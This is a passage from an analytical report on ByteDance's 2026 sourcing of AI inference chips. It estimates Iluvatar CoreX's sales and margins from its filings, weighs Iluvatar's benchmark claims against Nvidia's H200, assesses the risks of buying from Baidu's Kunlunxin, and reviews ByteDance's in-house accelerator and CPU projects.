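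Iluvatar devotes more of its filings to software compatibility. In 2025 the company launched a development platform that it describes as natively compatible with "mainstream GPU programming models", which presumably include CUDA. It says the platform made moving code more than 80% more efficient, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Developers have adapted more than 650 AI models to its chips through DeepSpark, its open-source project.

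Iluvatar told 雷峰网 (*天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*) that customers usually move an application to its chips within hours, but that tuning the application's performance can take several days to a week. ByteDance could reuse that tuning across thousands of identical chips, so it would spend less effort per chip than a hospital with a dozen.

### Who makes the chips

Iluvatar relies on outside manufacturers and does not name them in its interim results. The few public details concern packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. According to Caixin's digest, a disruption in packaging services lasted from November 2024 to February 2025, after which Iluvatar switched suppliers. The company also faced uncertainty from May to July 2025 over access to American chip-design software, and decided to favour vendors from other countries.

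Iluvatar has financial ties to two chip-packaging companies. Tongfu bought shares in Iluvatar's stock market listing, and Iluvatar paid 100 million yuan in 2026 for about 0.27% of SJ Semiconductor, which packages advanced chips in China. Either could be a supplier, but Iluvatar describes the SJ Semiconductor stake only as an investment in a promising industry.

The interim results leave open whether Iluvatar shares SMIC with Huawei and Cambricon, which would make it a weaker backup for ByteDance.

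### How many inference chips did Iluvatar sell?

Iluvatar did not publish the number of chips it sold in the first half of 2026. Dividing its Zhikai revenue by Huatai's average price gives a first estimate:

654.2 million yuan ÷ 12,000 yuan ≈ 54,500 chips

The true number was probably lower because prices had risen. Iluvatar attributes the growth to strong demand for inference and to an advanced version of the Zhikai, which led to "significant increases in both sales volume and selling price".

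That comparison is with the first half of 2025, when Iluvatar sold 9,500 Zhikai chips, according to Caixin's digest. They brought in 87 million yuan, or about 9,200 yuan each, so Huatai's 12,000 yuan already includes a rise of about 30%. Prices were unusually low in that half. Lee reports that the company attributed a sharp fall in its inference margin to competition and price cuts on old products.

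If 12,000 yuan was the average price for all of 2025, prices must have been higher in the second half. Iluvatar would have sold about 28,200 Zhikai chips that year, including 18,700 in the second half at about 13,400 yuan each. At that same price, it would have sold about 48,800 in the first half of 2026.

| Assumed average price | Basis | Zhikai chips sold | Multiple of first-half 2025 sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
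| 9,200 yuan | No rise since the first half of 2025 | 71,000 | 7.5 |
| 12,000 yuan | Huatai's estimate | 54,500 | 5.7 |
| 13,400 yuan | Implied price in the second half of 2025 | 48,800 | 5.1 |
| 18,400 yuan | Twice the price in the first half of 2025 | 35,600 | 3.7 |

The first row is an upper limit, since Iluvatar says prices rose. The last row is an illustration, but an advanced version could plausibly cost that much. A range of 35,000 to 50,000 chips seems reasonable. The profit margin on Zhikai chips rose only from 32.4% to 35.6%, so the cost of making each chip must have risen almost as fast as its price. This fits a switch to a more expensive chip better than a price increase on the old one.

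Tiangai chips add little to the total. They brought in 261.9 million yuan, which would mean about 6,000 to 7,500 chips at the prices estimated for 2025. Iluvatar reports that this revenue grew 38% from the first half of 2025, but it was a third less than the second half's 394 million yuan. Buyers may have been waiting for the new model that Iluvatar released in July.

### What the sales can show about ByteDance

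Most of these chips probably went to customers other than ByteDance. Iluvatar records revenue when it delivers a product, and the accounts end only 15 days after Reuters reported that ByteDance was still in talks.

The South China Morning Post reported the purchase as completed. If ByteDance had already received tens of thousands of chips by mid-June, it would have bought most of the Zhikai chips sold in the half-year. The revenue figures do not rule this out, because Iluvatar does not break down sales by customer.

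Several other details suggest that Iluvatar had gained large buyers. The number of customers it had ever served rose about 30%, from over 290 in June 2025 to over 380 a year later, while chip revenue more than tripled between the two half-years. Either the typical order must have become much bigger, or a few customers must have placed very large ones.

The annual report lists finance, retail, healthcare and transport as industries for Zhikai, and the interim results add internet companies and developers of large AI models. ByteDance is both, but so are Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Internet customers were also not entirely new in 2026, since Iluvatar mentions them elsewhere in its annual report.

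The balance sheet gives slight evidence against a firm order by June. Customers' advance payments for goods Iluvatar had yet to deliver fell from 127 million yuan in December to 54 million. A 20% deposit on a 600-million-yuan order would have been 120 million, so ByteDance had almost certainly not paid one. It could still have signed a contract, since a buyer its size could easily insist on paying after delivery.

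The accounts make the reported quantity plausible. If Iluvatar delivered 35,000 to 50,000 Zhikai chips in six months, supplying another 50,000 in the next six would be difficult but possible, provided it could raise production or delay other customers' orders.

To reach Huatai's full-year revenue forecast of 3.04 billion yuan, Iluvatar needed about 2.1 billion in the second half, more than twice its first-half revenue. ByteDance's order would provide 600 million of that at Huatai's price.

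### Falling margins and parts sold at a loss

Iluvatar's revenue nearly tripled, but its gross profit stayed at about 162 million yuan. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, fell from 50.1% to 17.2%.

Chips account for only a small part of the fall. Margins rose on both series, to 64.5% for Tiangai and 35.6% for Zhikai, but the less profitable Zhikai grew from 31% of chip revenue to 71%. This shift pulled the combined chip margin down from 50.3% to 43.9%. An order from ByteDance would lower it further, especially if ByteDance got a discount.

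A 171 million yuan loss on server components did far more damage. Iluvatar had bought the parts for its own reserves, then sold them to "certain customers" for 14.8 million yuan. They must have cost about 186 million, so the customers paid about 8% of the purchase price. Iluvatar says it accepted the loss because it had long-term strategic relationships with these customers and expected the sales to help future business with them.

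Selling parts this cheaply works much like a discount on chips. The loss would amount to a 26% discount if the same customers had bought every Zhikai chip sold in the half-year, and a larger one if they bought only some. The reported Zhikai margin leaves out this loss, so Iluvatar's most important customers may have effectively paid well below the published average price.

Iluvatar does not identify these customers either. Its component revenue equals its revenue from Hong Kong, at 14.78 million yuan, so the sales went through the city. No report connects ByteDance with the sales. It could have bought the parts through a Hong Kong company, and cheap components would fit the "favourable" price that Liu reported, but any other large customer could have bought them the same way.

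Iluvatar also wrote down unfinished inventory by 72 million yuan because of what it calls a new market and product strategy. Without the write-down and the component sales, its gross margin would have been about 44%.

### Cash, stock and a paper profit

Iluvatar's operations used 2.79 billion yuan of cash in six months, nearly three times its revenue. They had used 1.16 billion in all of 2025, according to Lee.

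| Million yuan | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventories | 710 | 1,968 |
| Prepayments and other receivables | 630 | 1,942 |
| Owed by customers | 577 | 1,238 |
| Owed to suppliers | 31 | 827 |
| Bank and other borrowings | 1,009 | 2,687 |
| Cash | 1,505 | 2,911 |

Iluvatar CoreX was buying chips and parts far ahead of its sales. Its inventories would have lasted about 15 months at the first half's rate of sales, and it had probably paid for more goods that had not yet arrived. A chipmaker would do this if it expected much larger orders or feared a component shortage.

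An order from ByteDance would explain only part of the inventory build-up. At Huatai's price and the reported Zhikai margin, 50,000 chips would cost Iluvatar about 390 million yuan to make, a fifth of its June inventories. If the larger orders Iluvatar was preparing for do not come, it may have to write off more stock.

Customers were also slow to pay. They owed 1.24 billion yuan at the end of June, more than Iluvatar's revenue for the half-year. A very large buyer that took months to pay would add to the strain, even if the sale was profitable.

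Iluvatar still reported a net profit of 106 million yuan, its first in the five years for which it has published figures. The profit came from 760 million yuan of investment gains, almost all of them on its stake in SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company that listed in Shanghai during the half-year. The stake, bought for 100 million yuan, was worth 856 million by 30 June. Iluvatar still held the shares and could not yet sell them because of a lock-up.

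Without the investment gains, Iluvatar would have lost about 650 million yuan. Lee had predicted a loss of 590 million to 730 million on this basis. Research and development cost 559 million, more than three times the gross profit.

This weakness does not show up in "adjusted net profit", the measure Iluvatar prefers, which leaves out share-based pay and listing costs but includes the investment gains. Adjusted net profit improved from a loss of 300 million yuan to a profit of 246 million. Without the gains, the adjusted loss would have widened to 514 million.

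### The July share placing

Iluvatar's cash on 30 June would barely have covered another six months of cash use at the first half's rate. In July the company raised HK$7.07 billion, or HK$7.03 billion after costs, through a placing, a sale of new shares to selected investors. The new shares made up about 5.5% of the company afterwards. The proceeds, about 6 billion yuan, would cover roughly a year of cash use at that rate.

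Iluvatar set aside about 60% of the money for critical materials and components and for making its supply chain more resilient, according to Lee. The company said it had to buy early because demand for AI clusters was growing and memory and some other parts were scarce. Six months earlier, it had planned to spend about 80% of its listing proceeds on research and development, so its most urgent need had apparently changed from designing chips to getting enough parts to build them.

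The sum for materials is about 3.6 billion yuan, nine times the estimated cost of making 50,000 Zhikai chips. Iluvatar was therefore preparing for much more business than the reported ByteDance order.

In August the board also proposed giving shareholders two new shares for every one they held. This would triple the number of shares to 807.5 million without raising money, and it explains the apparent split in the autumn share prices.

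### The roadmap and the fourth-generation Tiangai

On 26 January 2026, less than three weeks after listing, Iluvatar announced a plan to overtake Nvidia's Rubin architecture, the successor to Blackwell, by 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's GPU Vendors Roll Out New Architectures and Products* (2026). The plan's four architectures are Tianshu, Tianxuan, Tianji and Tianquan. Iluvatar said Tianshu had already beaten Nvidia's Hopper generation by about 20% on the DeepSeek V3 model, according to Particle News' *Iluvatar CoreX Maps GPU Roadmap Targeting Nvidia Rubin by 2027*. Tianji was meant to compete with Blackwell in 2026.

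Outsiders had little information to check these claims against. TrendForce cites Wccftech's comment that few public details were available even on the older Tiangai 100 and 150.

In its interim results, Iluvatar says it released a new flagship, "TG Gen 4", in July. This is almost certainly the Tiangai 300, which it launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that month. The chip uses the Tianshu architecture, the first of the four on the roadmap. At the end of October, Iluvatar was still comparing this chip with the H200, a Hopper product, so it would have had to move to a later architecture very quickly to match Blackwell by the end of the year.

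### Does the Tiangai 300 beat the H200?

Iluvatar demonstrated the Tiangai 300 to journalists on 28 October 2026, and DIGITIMES reported on 2 November that the chip had outperformed the H200 in selected inference tests. Most of the results came from Iluvatar. Shanghai INESA, a state-owned company, ran the only outside test, in July.

| Test | Run by | Tiangai 300's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total throughput per card, with prefill and decode on separate hardware | Shanghai INESA | 5% higher than H200 |
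| Attention, the step that reads the cache, with a 64,000-token context | Iluvatar's laboratory | 5% better than H200 |
| Expert blocks of the GLM-5.3 model, at the same scale | Iluvatar's laboratory | 15% higher throughput than H200 |
| Wait for the first token in agent tasks, with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Iluvatar's laboratory | 10–30% shorter than H200 |
| Multimodal generation | Iluvatar's laboratory | 2–5% higher throughput than H200 |
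| Recommendation systems | Iluvatar's laboratory | 21% higher throughput than H200 |
| Images from text | Live demonstration | 17% more images per second than H200 |
| Training the Qwen3-32B model on eight cards | Live demonstration | 33% higher throughput than H100 |

The INESA result is the most useful because it covers a whole request and Iluvatar did not run the test. INESA tested four models in three kinds of use, but 雷峰网 points out that the 5% lead applies only to a typical deployment with prefill and decode separated. A lead this small could easily disappear with another model or better-tuned software on the Nvidia side.

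Iluvatar's 15% lead is on expert blocks, which are only part of the model's computation. A chip's lead on that part can be larger than its lead overall, so the result is compatible with INESA's 5%.

The live image test was less favourable than it looked. According to TecStudio, the Tiangai 300 finished all its tasks at 0.101 images per second, while the H200 finished 87.5% of them at 0.086. If the H200's rate counts only completed images, its failures explain most of the gap:

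0.086 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.098 images per second

On that assumption, the Tiangai 300's lead falls from 17% to about 3%, in line with the laboratory's figure for multimodal generation. The H200's failures might have come from how Iluvatar set it up. The Tiangai 300 also took 0.64 seconds longer to finish the same task.

For training, Iluvatar compared the Tiangai 300 with the older H100. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 but has much more memory and bandwidth, so the Tiangai 300's lead over the H200 could have been smaller.

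凤凰网's account also raises doubts about what counts as one chip. Each Tiangai 300 card has 144 GB of memory, but Iluvatar's largest system has 144 GPUs and only about 10.1 TB in total:

10.1 TB ÷ 144 GPUs ≈ 70 GB per GPU

This is about half a card's memory, so each card probably carries two GPUs, though the large system could instead use a version with less memory. If each card does carry two, the INESA test compared two Iluvatar GPUs with one H200, and each Iluvatar GPU was only about half as fast. A buyer would care about a card's price and power consumption, but may not care how many GPUs it carries.

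The published results omit price, power use and the Tiangai 300's memory bandwidth. Iluvatar claims that its 144-GPU system costs about 40% less per token than "mainstream international" systems, but doesn't name any. 雷峰网 says customers still need to compare how many requests each system can handle at the same response time, how it performs over long periods, and what the equipment, electricity and maintenance cost.

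The benchmarks are of very little use for judging the chips in the June talks, which were probably mostly Zhikai chips. Iluvatar did not launch the Tiangai 300 until July. If the Tiangai 300 performs as well in ByteDance's data centres as it did in INESA's test, it would be a stronger candidate for later orders.

In one demonstration, Iluvatar divided decode much as ByteDance's engineers had, but used chips from two makers. The Tiangai 300 handled prefill and the part of decode that reads the cache, while another company's chip ran the experts. Iluvatar said this cut the delay in decode by 60%.

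## Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, as a supplier to rivals

Kunlunxin, the other Chinese chipmaker in Reuters's June report, was the stronger candidate by volume. It shipped about 116,000 AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to IDC figures in 快科技's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026), compared with Iluvatar's 45,000. But its controlling shareholder, Baidu, competes with ByteDance in search, chatbots and cloud computing. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Chinese media quoted a person close to the matter as saying that ByteDance did not currently intend to work with Kunlunxin. No purchase appears to have become public by early December 2026.

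### From Baidu's chip team to a separate company

Kunlunxin began as an AI chip design team inside Baidu. Baidu later split it off, kept control and brought in outside investors over several funding rounds. A 金融界 article puts Baidu's stake at 57.67% and Kunlunxin's value in the latest round at about 21 billion yuan ($3.1 billion). An AI system wrote the article from third-party data, and Kunlunxin has no public prospectus to check the figures against.

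If the figure for Baidu's stake is correct, other investors own about 42% of Kunlunxin. They profit from a chip sale to any buyer, but Baidu also has to consider what the buyer will do with the chips.

### The chips and the roadmap

Kunlunxin's main product is the P800, a third-generation chip released in 2024. Its fourth-generation M100 is for inference, and Baidu plans to follow it with the M300, which is for both training and inference.

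| Chip | Availability | Memory | 16-bit operations per second, trillions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P800 | Since 2024 | 96 GB | 345 |
| M100 | Late 2026 | Slightly under 96 GB | – |
| M300 | Planned for 2027 | – | – |
| Several chips on the new N architecture | Planned for 2028 | – | – |
| Nvidia H20, for comparison | Since 2024 | 96 GB | 148 |

The P800 has as much memory as the H20 and is 2.3 times as fast at arithmetic. Processing a 1,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier would take at least 0.41 seconds on the P800, against 0.95 on the H20. The model's weights would leave 26 GB of the P800's memory free, enough for one user with a context of 128,000 tokens. 快科技 does not give the P800's memory bandwidth, so its decode speed is unknown.

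Baidu announced the M100 in November 2025 and first showed it publicly in July 2026. According to 快科技, Kunlunxin designed it mainly to compete with Nvidia's H20 and makes it with an entirely Chinese supply chain. The article does not name the manufacturer. If it is SMIC, which also makes chips for Huawei and Cambricon, the M100 would be a weak backup for ByteDance's existing suppliers.

Baidu said on 12 November that the M100 chip had reached the market on schedule, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily article. But four days later, it said in its quarterly results that the M100 should be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, as 第一财经's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reported. Both statements can be true if the first customers received small batches.

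Kunlunxin could hardly have delivered tens of thousands of M100s to ByteDance in 2026, so a large order that year would have been mostly for the P800, a two-year-old design.

Baidu first planned to launch the M300 in early 2027, but in November it gave the date only as 2027. It has not published the chip's specifications. 快科技 reports that Kunlunxin is also developing another high-performance chip, in the P series, to compete with Huawei's Ascend 950.

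### Evidence from large systems

Baidu switched on a cluster of 32,000 P800 chips in April 2025. The cluster is good evidence that Kunlunxin can make and connect chips in large numbers, but it is little evidence of how much useful work they do together.

A year later Baidu switched on its first Tianchi "supernode", which links 256 P800 accelerators closely enough for them to work almost as one machine. This helps with models too large for a single server. 快科技 reports that its throughput was 25% higher than the previous generation's and its inference 50% more efficient.

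The next supernode will have 1,024 chips in eight cabinets, with optical links between them. Baidu plans to sell it in 2027, a year earlier than it had intended, according to 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026). Baidu says one system can train a model with five trillion parameters. A person familiar with the product told Southern Metropolis Daily that it uses the M300, so outsiders can't test the training claim until that chip is released.

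For a buyer of inference chips, Baidu's experience with its own models is more relevant. A sponsored article on Caixin's website describes how Baidu's engineers used an automated research system to speed up the ERNIE 5.5 Flash model on the P800. The system repeatedly changed the code, ran it and kept a record of what worked. In a low-latency test, the best version generated output about 6.2 times as fast as the starting version and passed every correctness check. One attempt replaced custom communication code with a general-purpose version and made the model 14% slower.

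The article gives no absolute speeds, so a poor starting point could explain much of the gain. Even so, a sixfold difference on the same hardware means a buyer's results would depend heavily on software. ByteDance could measure only a fraction of the speed that Baidu gets from a P800.

Baidu also says that ERNIE Lightning (文心闪电), a reasoning model it built for search, can run on a single server with eight Kunlunxin chips. The company claims that tuning the model and chip together cut the cost of calling the inference engine by more than 30%, and that the return on investment was 50% higher than on comparable chips. As 东方财富网 notes, Baidu did not name the other chips or explain how it calculated the return, so the 50% figure can't be used to compare suppliers.

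Baidu has also announced a storage cabinet that could suit Doubao's agent traffic. It keeps key-value caches for reuse across a conversation. Baidu says the cabinet cuts the wait for the first token by 90% when the cache already holds the relevant text, but most of that benefit comes from skipping prefill, which ByteDance can also do with other chips.

### Customers outside Baidu

By June 2026, Kunlunxin was doing more business with outside customers than with Baidu, a person at the company told Southern Metropolis Daily. The newspaper did not give an exact share or say whether the comparison was based on revenue or number of chips.

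Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 cards in 2025. If half of them, or 58,000, had gone to outside customers, an order from ByteDance as large as the one it discussed with Iluvatar would have nearly doubled Kunlunxin's outside sales.

According to IDC, Kunlunxin tied with Cambricon for third place among Chinese suppliers, behind Huawei, which shipped 812,000 cards, and Alibaba's T-Head, which shipped 265,000. Kunlunxin accounted for 7% of the 1.65 million cards shipped by Chinese companies and about 3% of the whole Chinese market.

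Kunlunxin's known customers include the state-owned telecom carrier China Mobile. In August, Baidu said Kunlunxin had delivered several P800 clusters of around 10,000 cards each since the start of 2025, according to Yicai. The buyers were in the internet, finance, energy and manufacturing industries, and deliveries ranged from a few dozen cards to tens of thousands. These clusters could make up a large part of outside sales, since three of them would contain about 30,000 cards.

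In November Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, said Baidu had sold customers more than 30 Kunlunxin clusters, but did not give their sizes. Shen described Baidu as the seller, so some of Kunlunxin's outside customers may have had to deal with Baidu's cloud business to buy their chips.

The evidence that Tencent buys the chips is thin because it comes from only one of Reuters's sources. Southern Metropolis Daily repeated the claim in November, but its wording almost exactly matches a market rumour that was circulating on 29 June, so it is probably not independent confirmation. If Tencent does buy the chips, it would be a useful precedent for ByteDance, because both companies compete with Baidu in chatbots and cloud computing.

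### ByteDance's reported lack of interest

On 29 June, Yicai asked about the rumour that Tencent was already a customer and ByteDance was considering the chips. A person close to the matter replied that ByteDance did not currently intend to work with Kunlunxin. China Securities Journal published the same answer about three hours later and attributed it to a person close to ByteDance. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person.

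Southern Metropolis Daily later treated this as a denial from ByteDance's side. ByteDance does not appear to have made a public statement under its own name.

The denial does not prove the Reuters report wrong. ByteDance could have considered the chips in early June and rejected them by the end of the month, or its engineers could have been testing them before managers made a decision. ByteDance may also have issued the denial partly because news of Kunlunxin's listing plans had come out the day before, and Kunlunxin could have used ByteDance's name to attract investors.

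Still, the later statement deserves more weight because it is more recent, it addresses Kunlunxin directly, and Reuters had reported only that ByteDance was considering the chips. The person did not deny the talks with Iluvatar, but neither outlet's report suggests that anyone asked about them.

### Why buying from Baidu is awkward

Baidu and ByteDance compete for the same users. Baidu's main app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, down from 655 million in the first quarter, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million. Baidu's online marketing revenue fell 22% year on year to 11.9 billion yuan in the third quarter.

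快马财媒 partly blames Doubao and similar apps, where younger users increasingly take their questions. Baidu cites a weak economy, changing competition and its decision to put the user experience of AI search ahead of short-term revenue. Either way, more computing for Doubao is not in the interest of Baidu's search business.

Like Volcano Engine, Baidu rents out AI chips and sells access to models. Its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled, and outside customers' spending on tokens rose more than twelvefold.

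This growth makes a shortage the most serious risk for ByteDance. In August, Baidu's executives told investors that chip supply could remain constrained in the short term. In a shortage, Kunlunxin would have to choose between ByteDance and other customers, including Baidu's cloud business, which has its own commitments to customers. The cloud business's three largest accelerator-rental customers all signed multi-year renewals in 2026, one of them for six times as long as before, and Goldman Sachs says more customers are paying in advance.

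Government buyers may also compete for the M100. In September it was added to an official list of AI chips certified as secure and reliable, which helps open the market to it as government and state-owned companies replace foreign technology.

A large order would also give information to a competitor. Kunlunxin would learn from the delivery dates and quantities how quickly ByteDance planned to expand. It could learn more while tuning the chips, because a supplier's engineers work best when they know the model's structure, its number formats and the usual length of prompts and answers. Baidu could use those details and the chip's speed to estimate what it costs ByteDance to serve a Doubao user.

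ByteDance could keep most of this to itself by doing the tuning in-house or giving Kunlunxin only public models. That would take more time and might reduce speed. The P800 result suggests how much expert tuning can matter, and Baidu's engineers have years of practice with the chip.

ByteDance would rely on Kunlunxin for the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Kunlunxin has good reason to support new features of Baidu's ERNIE models first. If ByteDance's next Doubao model used a new type of attention, ByteDance might have to write the code for it or wait for Kunlunxin to do so.

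These risks mostly concern future orders and models. Once ByteDance owned the chips, Baidu could not take them back, and software that already worked would keep working. Renting the same chips from Baidu's cloud would be riskier, because Baidu would also control the machines.

### What could reduce the risks

A supply contract could fix delivery dates, set penalties for delays and limit who at Kunlunxin sees ByteDance's plans. It could also give ByteDance access to the source code of key software. Penalties would help only if they cost Baidu more than it stood to gain from keeping the chips.

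Using several suppliers is a more dependable safeguard because ByteDance can enforce it alone. If Kunlunxin missed a delivery, ByteDance would have less capacity than planned, but the service would keep running. For example, if Kunlunxin supplied 5% of ByteDance's inference capacity and delivered only half of an order meant to double that amount, ByteDance would be short by about 2.5% of its current capacity.

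ByteDance already accepts some risk of this kind with Huawei, one of its main chip suppliers, which also runs a cloud business that competes with Volcano Engine. But Huawei ships seven times as many cards as Kunlunxin, so ByteDance would find it much harder to do without Huawei. With Huawei, Cambricon and possibly Iluvatar available, ByteDance can be more selective about a fourth supplier.

A separate stock market listing would give ByteDance only limited protection. Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose significant dealings with a controlling shareholder and to get the other shareholders' approval for the largest ones. This would make it harder for Baidu to take scarce chips at a low price. But Baidu would probably still control Kunlunxin, and no listing rule would oblige the company to serve ByteDance first.

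### What Baidu would gain and give up

Kunlunxin does not publish the P800's price, but 50,000 yuan is a reasonable figure for illustration, based on Cambricon's estimated average price. At that price, 50,000 chips would bring in 2.5 billion yuan, about 30% of Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure revenue for one quarter.

The sale would also spread the cost of designing chips over more units, and ByteDance's engineers would find faults that smaller customers miss. Baidu might gain more from the effect of ByteDance's name on Kunlunxin's valuation than from the order itself. At the $50 billion valuation that Kunlunxin reportedly wants, a 1% rise would add about $290 million, or 1.9 billion yuan, to the value of Baidu's stake, which is almost certainly more than the profit on a 2.5-billion-yuan order.

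Against this, Baidu could not rent out a chip that ByteDance had bought. Suppose that Baidu's cloud would otherwise have bought it at the same price, rented it out 70% of the time for three years, and made a profit of 1 yuan per hour:

3 × 8,760 hours × 70% × 1 yuan ≈ 18,400 yuan

To persuade Baidu to give up that profit, ByteDance would have to pay Kunlunxin more than the normal price. Baidu would get only 57.67% of any extra payment, because the rest belongs to the other shareholders:

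18,400 yuan ÷ 57.67% ≈ 31,900 yuan

ByteDance would therefore have to pay about 64% above the assumed price for Baidu to break even, although the other shareholders would welcome any premium. The hourly profit is an assumption, but Baidu's interests conflict with the other shareholders' at any positive figure. The conflict also depends on chips being scarce, because if Kunlunxin could make as many as it could sell, a sale to ByteDance would cost Baidu's cloud nothing.

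ByteDance could not get enough chips in 2026, so any it did not get from Kunlunxin would have been harder to replace than in a well-supplied market. There, ByteDance would have bought elsewhere, and refusing to sell would have cost Baidu revenue without slowing Doubao.

### The unfinished listing

Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026. In May it began the preparatory stage for a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. During this stage, advisers get a company ready to apply.

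On 28 June The Information reported, citing two sources, that Kunlunxin was seeking a $50 billion valuation in a Hong Kong IPO. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Baidu did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose more than 8% the next day.

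The target was about 16 times Kunlunxin's reported value in its last funding round, but it was in line with the market that month. Iluvatar's peak value of HK$170 billion equaled about HK$3.8 million per chip shipped in 2025. At $50 billion (HK$390 billion), Kunlunxin would have been worth HK$3.4 million per card.

By November, Iluvatar's value had fallen to about HK$43 billion, and the same ratio would have made Kunlunxin worth around $14 billion. Baidu as a whole was worth HK$190 billion on 17 November, according to 快马财媒. Its stake in Kunlunxin alone would have been worth about HK$225 billion at the target price of $50 billion. Investors often value a parent company at less than the sum of its parts, but a gap this large suggests that few of them still believed Kunlunxin was worth that price.

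*昆仑芯IPO推迟？* (可, 2026) reported that Baidu denied rumours of a delay to the listing in early November, though falling prices would have been a good reason to wait. The company said that the application was still confidential and that it could not disclose its progress, and it gave no date. On 12 November, Southern Metropolis Daily wrote that the Hong Kong offering had made no progress. No public prospectus or completed listing appears to have followed by early December.

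Without a prospectus, outsiders cannot check Kunlunxin's revenue, its dependence on Baidu, or Tencent's reported purchases. A prospectus would normally disclose sales to the controlling shareholder and the percentage of revenue from the largest customers, though it might not name those customers.

### Investors asked to buy chips

According to The Information, Kunlunxin also asked prospective investors to buy its chips, in amounts worth three to seven times their planned share subscriptions. An investor who wanted $10 million of shares would have been asked to buy $30 million to $70 million of chips. Nobody has reported how many investors agreed.

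Kunlunxin could hardly have imposed this on every investor. Suppose it sold 5% of the company at the target valuation, raising $2.5 billion. Hong Kong could absorb that, since companies raised nearly $44 billion in share sales there in the first half of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO*). But the chip orders tied to those shares would total $7.5 billion to $17.5 billion. At 50,000 yuan each, that is 1.0 to 2.4 million chips, or 9 to 20 times what Kunlunxin shipped in 2025. More likely, it approached a few large investors that could use the chips or resell them.

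Such orders are hard to interpret because the buyer is also paying for access to shares. Iluvatar's shares opened 31.5% above their offer price. An investor who expected the same gain from Kunlunxin would expect to make $3.15 million on $10 million of shares. If the investor had to buy $30 million of chips to get those shares, that profit would be equivalent to a 10.5% discount on the chips. The investor could resell them at 10% below cost and still make a profit, even if it had no use for them. If the required order were seven times the subscription, the equivalent discount would fall to 4.5%, so the larger requirement is a better test of whether a buyer wants the chips.

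The orders could also come from companies that had planned to buy Kunlunxin chips anyway. That demand would be real, but the listing would at most have led them to buy sooner. Sales might then drop the following year, after investors had used the first year's figures to value the company.

To judge demand from Kunlunxin's future accounts, a reader would need to know how much revenue came from its own shareholders, whether they paid the normal price, and whether they ordered again after getting their shares. An order from ByteDance without an investment attached would be much clearer evidence of demand, but the 29 June statement gave Kunlunxin little reason to expect one soon.

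## ByteDance's own chips

Designing its own accelerators would make ByteDance less dependent on Baidu, Nvidia and other chipmakers. In February 2026 it reportedly planned to make at least 100,000 inference chips that year, twice as many as it later discussed buying from Iluvatar. But the design it sent for manufacture in 2026 performed worse than expected, and by November its engineers were working on a successor. ByteDance is also developing a server CPU, which some coverage has confused with the accelerator.

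### The inference accelerator

ByteDance began building an AI chip team in 2019, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which summarises a LatePost article. The team modelled its accelerator on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which pass data through large grids of simple multiplying units. The team wanted better performance and lower power use on ByteDance's workloads.

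In June 2024, two people told Reuters that ByteDance was working with the US chip designer Broadcom on a 5-nanometre AI processor. TSMC would make it, and the design would comply with US export rules, according to TMTPOST's *ByteDance Partners With Broadcom to Develop Advanced AI Chips*. It is unclear whether that design led to the later one.

ByteDance's 2026 plan for an inference chip codenamed SeedChip became public on 11 February in *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026). ByteDance expected samples by the end of March and planned to make at least 100,000 chips during the year. One source said the company wanted to raise production gradually to as many as 350,000, but gave no date.

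The talks with Samsung also covered access to memory chips, which were in very short supply. Samsung makes both processors and memory, so one agreement could have secured the two parts ByteDance most needed. Samsung declined to comment. A ByteDance spokesperson said the information about the project was inaccurate but did not say which part.

LatePost reported in November that the chip reached tape-out in 2026, when engineers send a finished design for manufacture, but fell short of expectations. It also reported that Shi Yunfeng, who led the AI chip team, had submitted a resignation and was handing over the work. This account supports the existence of an accelerator project, but not the volumes or the Samsung talks. TechNode doesn't use the name SeedChip, but the timing suggests it is the same chip. No public report appears to show that ByteDance signed a contract with Samsung or made the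 planned 100,000 chips.

In a much more positive article from June, *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点*, 鲍 wrote that several of ByteDance's designs had worked at the first attempt and that early AI chips were already in production. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, because a chip can work correctly and still be slower than planned. But LatePost's account is the better guide to the project's state in December because it is later and deals specifically with the accelerator.

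According to the same June article, ByteDance had more than 1,000 people working on chips, including over 500 on AI chips and about 200 on CPUs. Others worked on video processors and on data processing units, which handle network and storage traffic.

### Custom chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek

ByteDance has also turned to outside designers for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for a narrow set of tasks. In May, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had agreed to supply millions of them for ByteDance's AI agent software, according to The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*. Qualcomm would also help ByteDance turn a completed in-house design into a chip ready for production. Reuters could not verify the deal, according to its article *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*.

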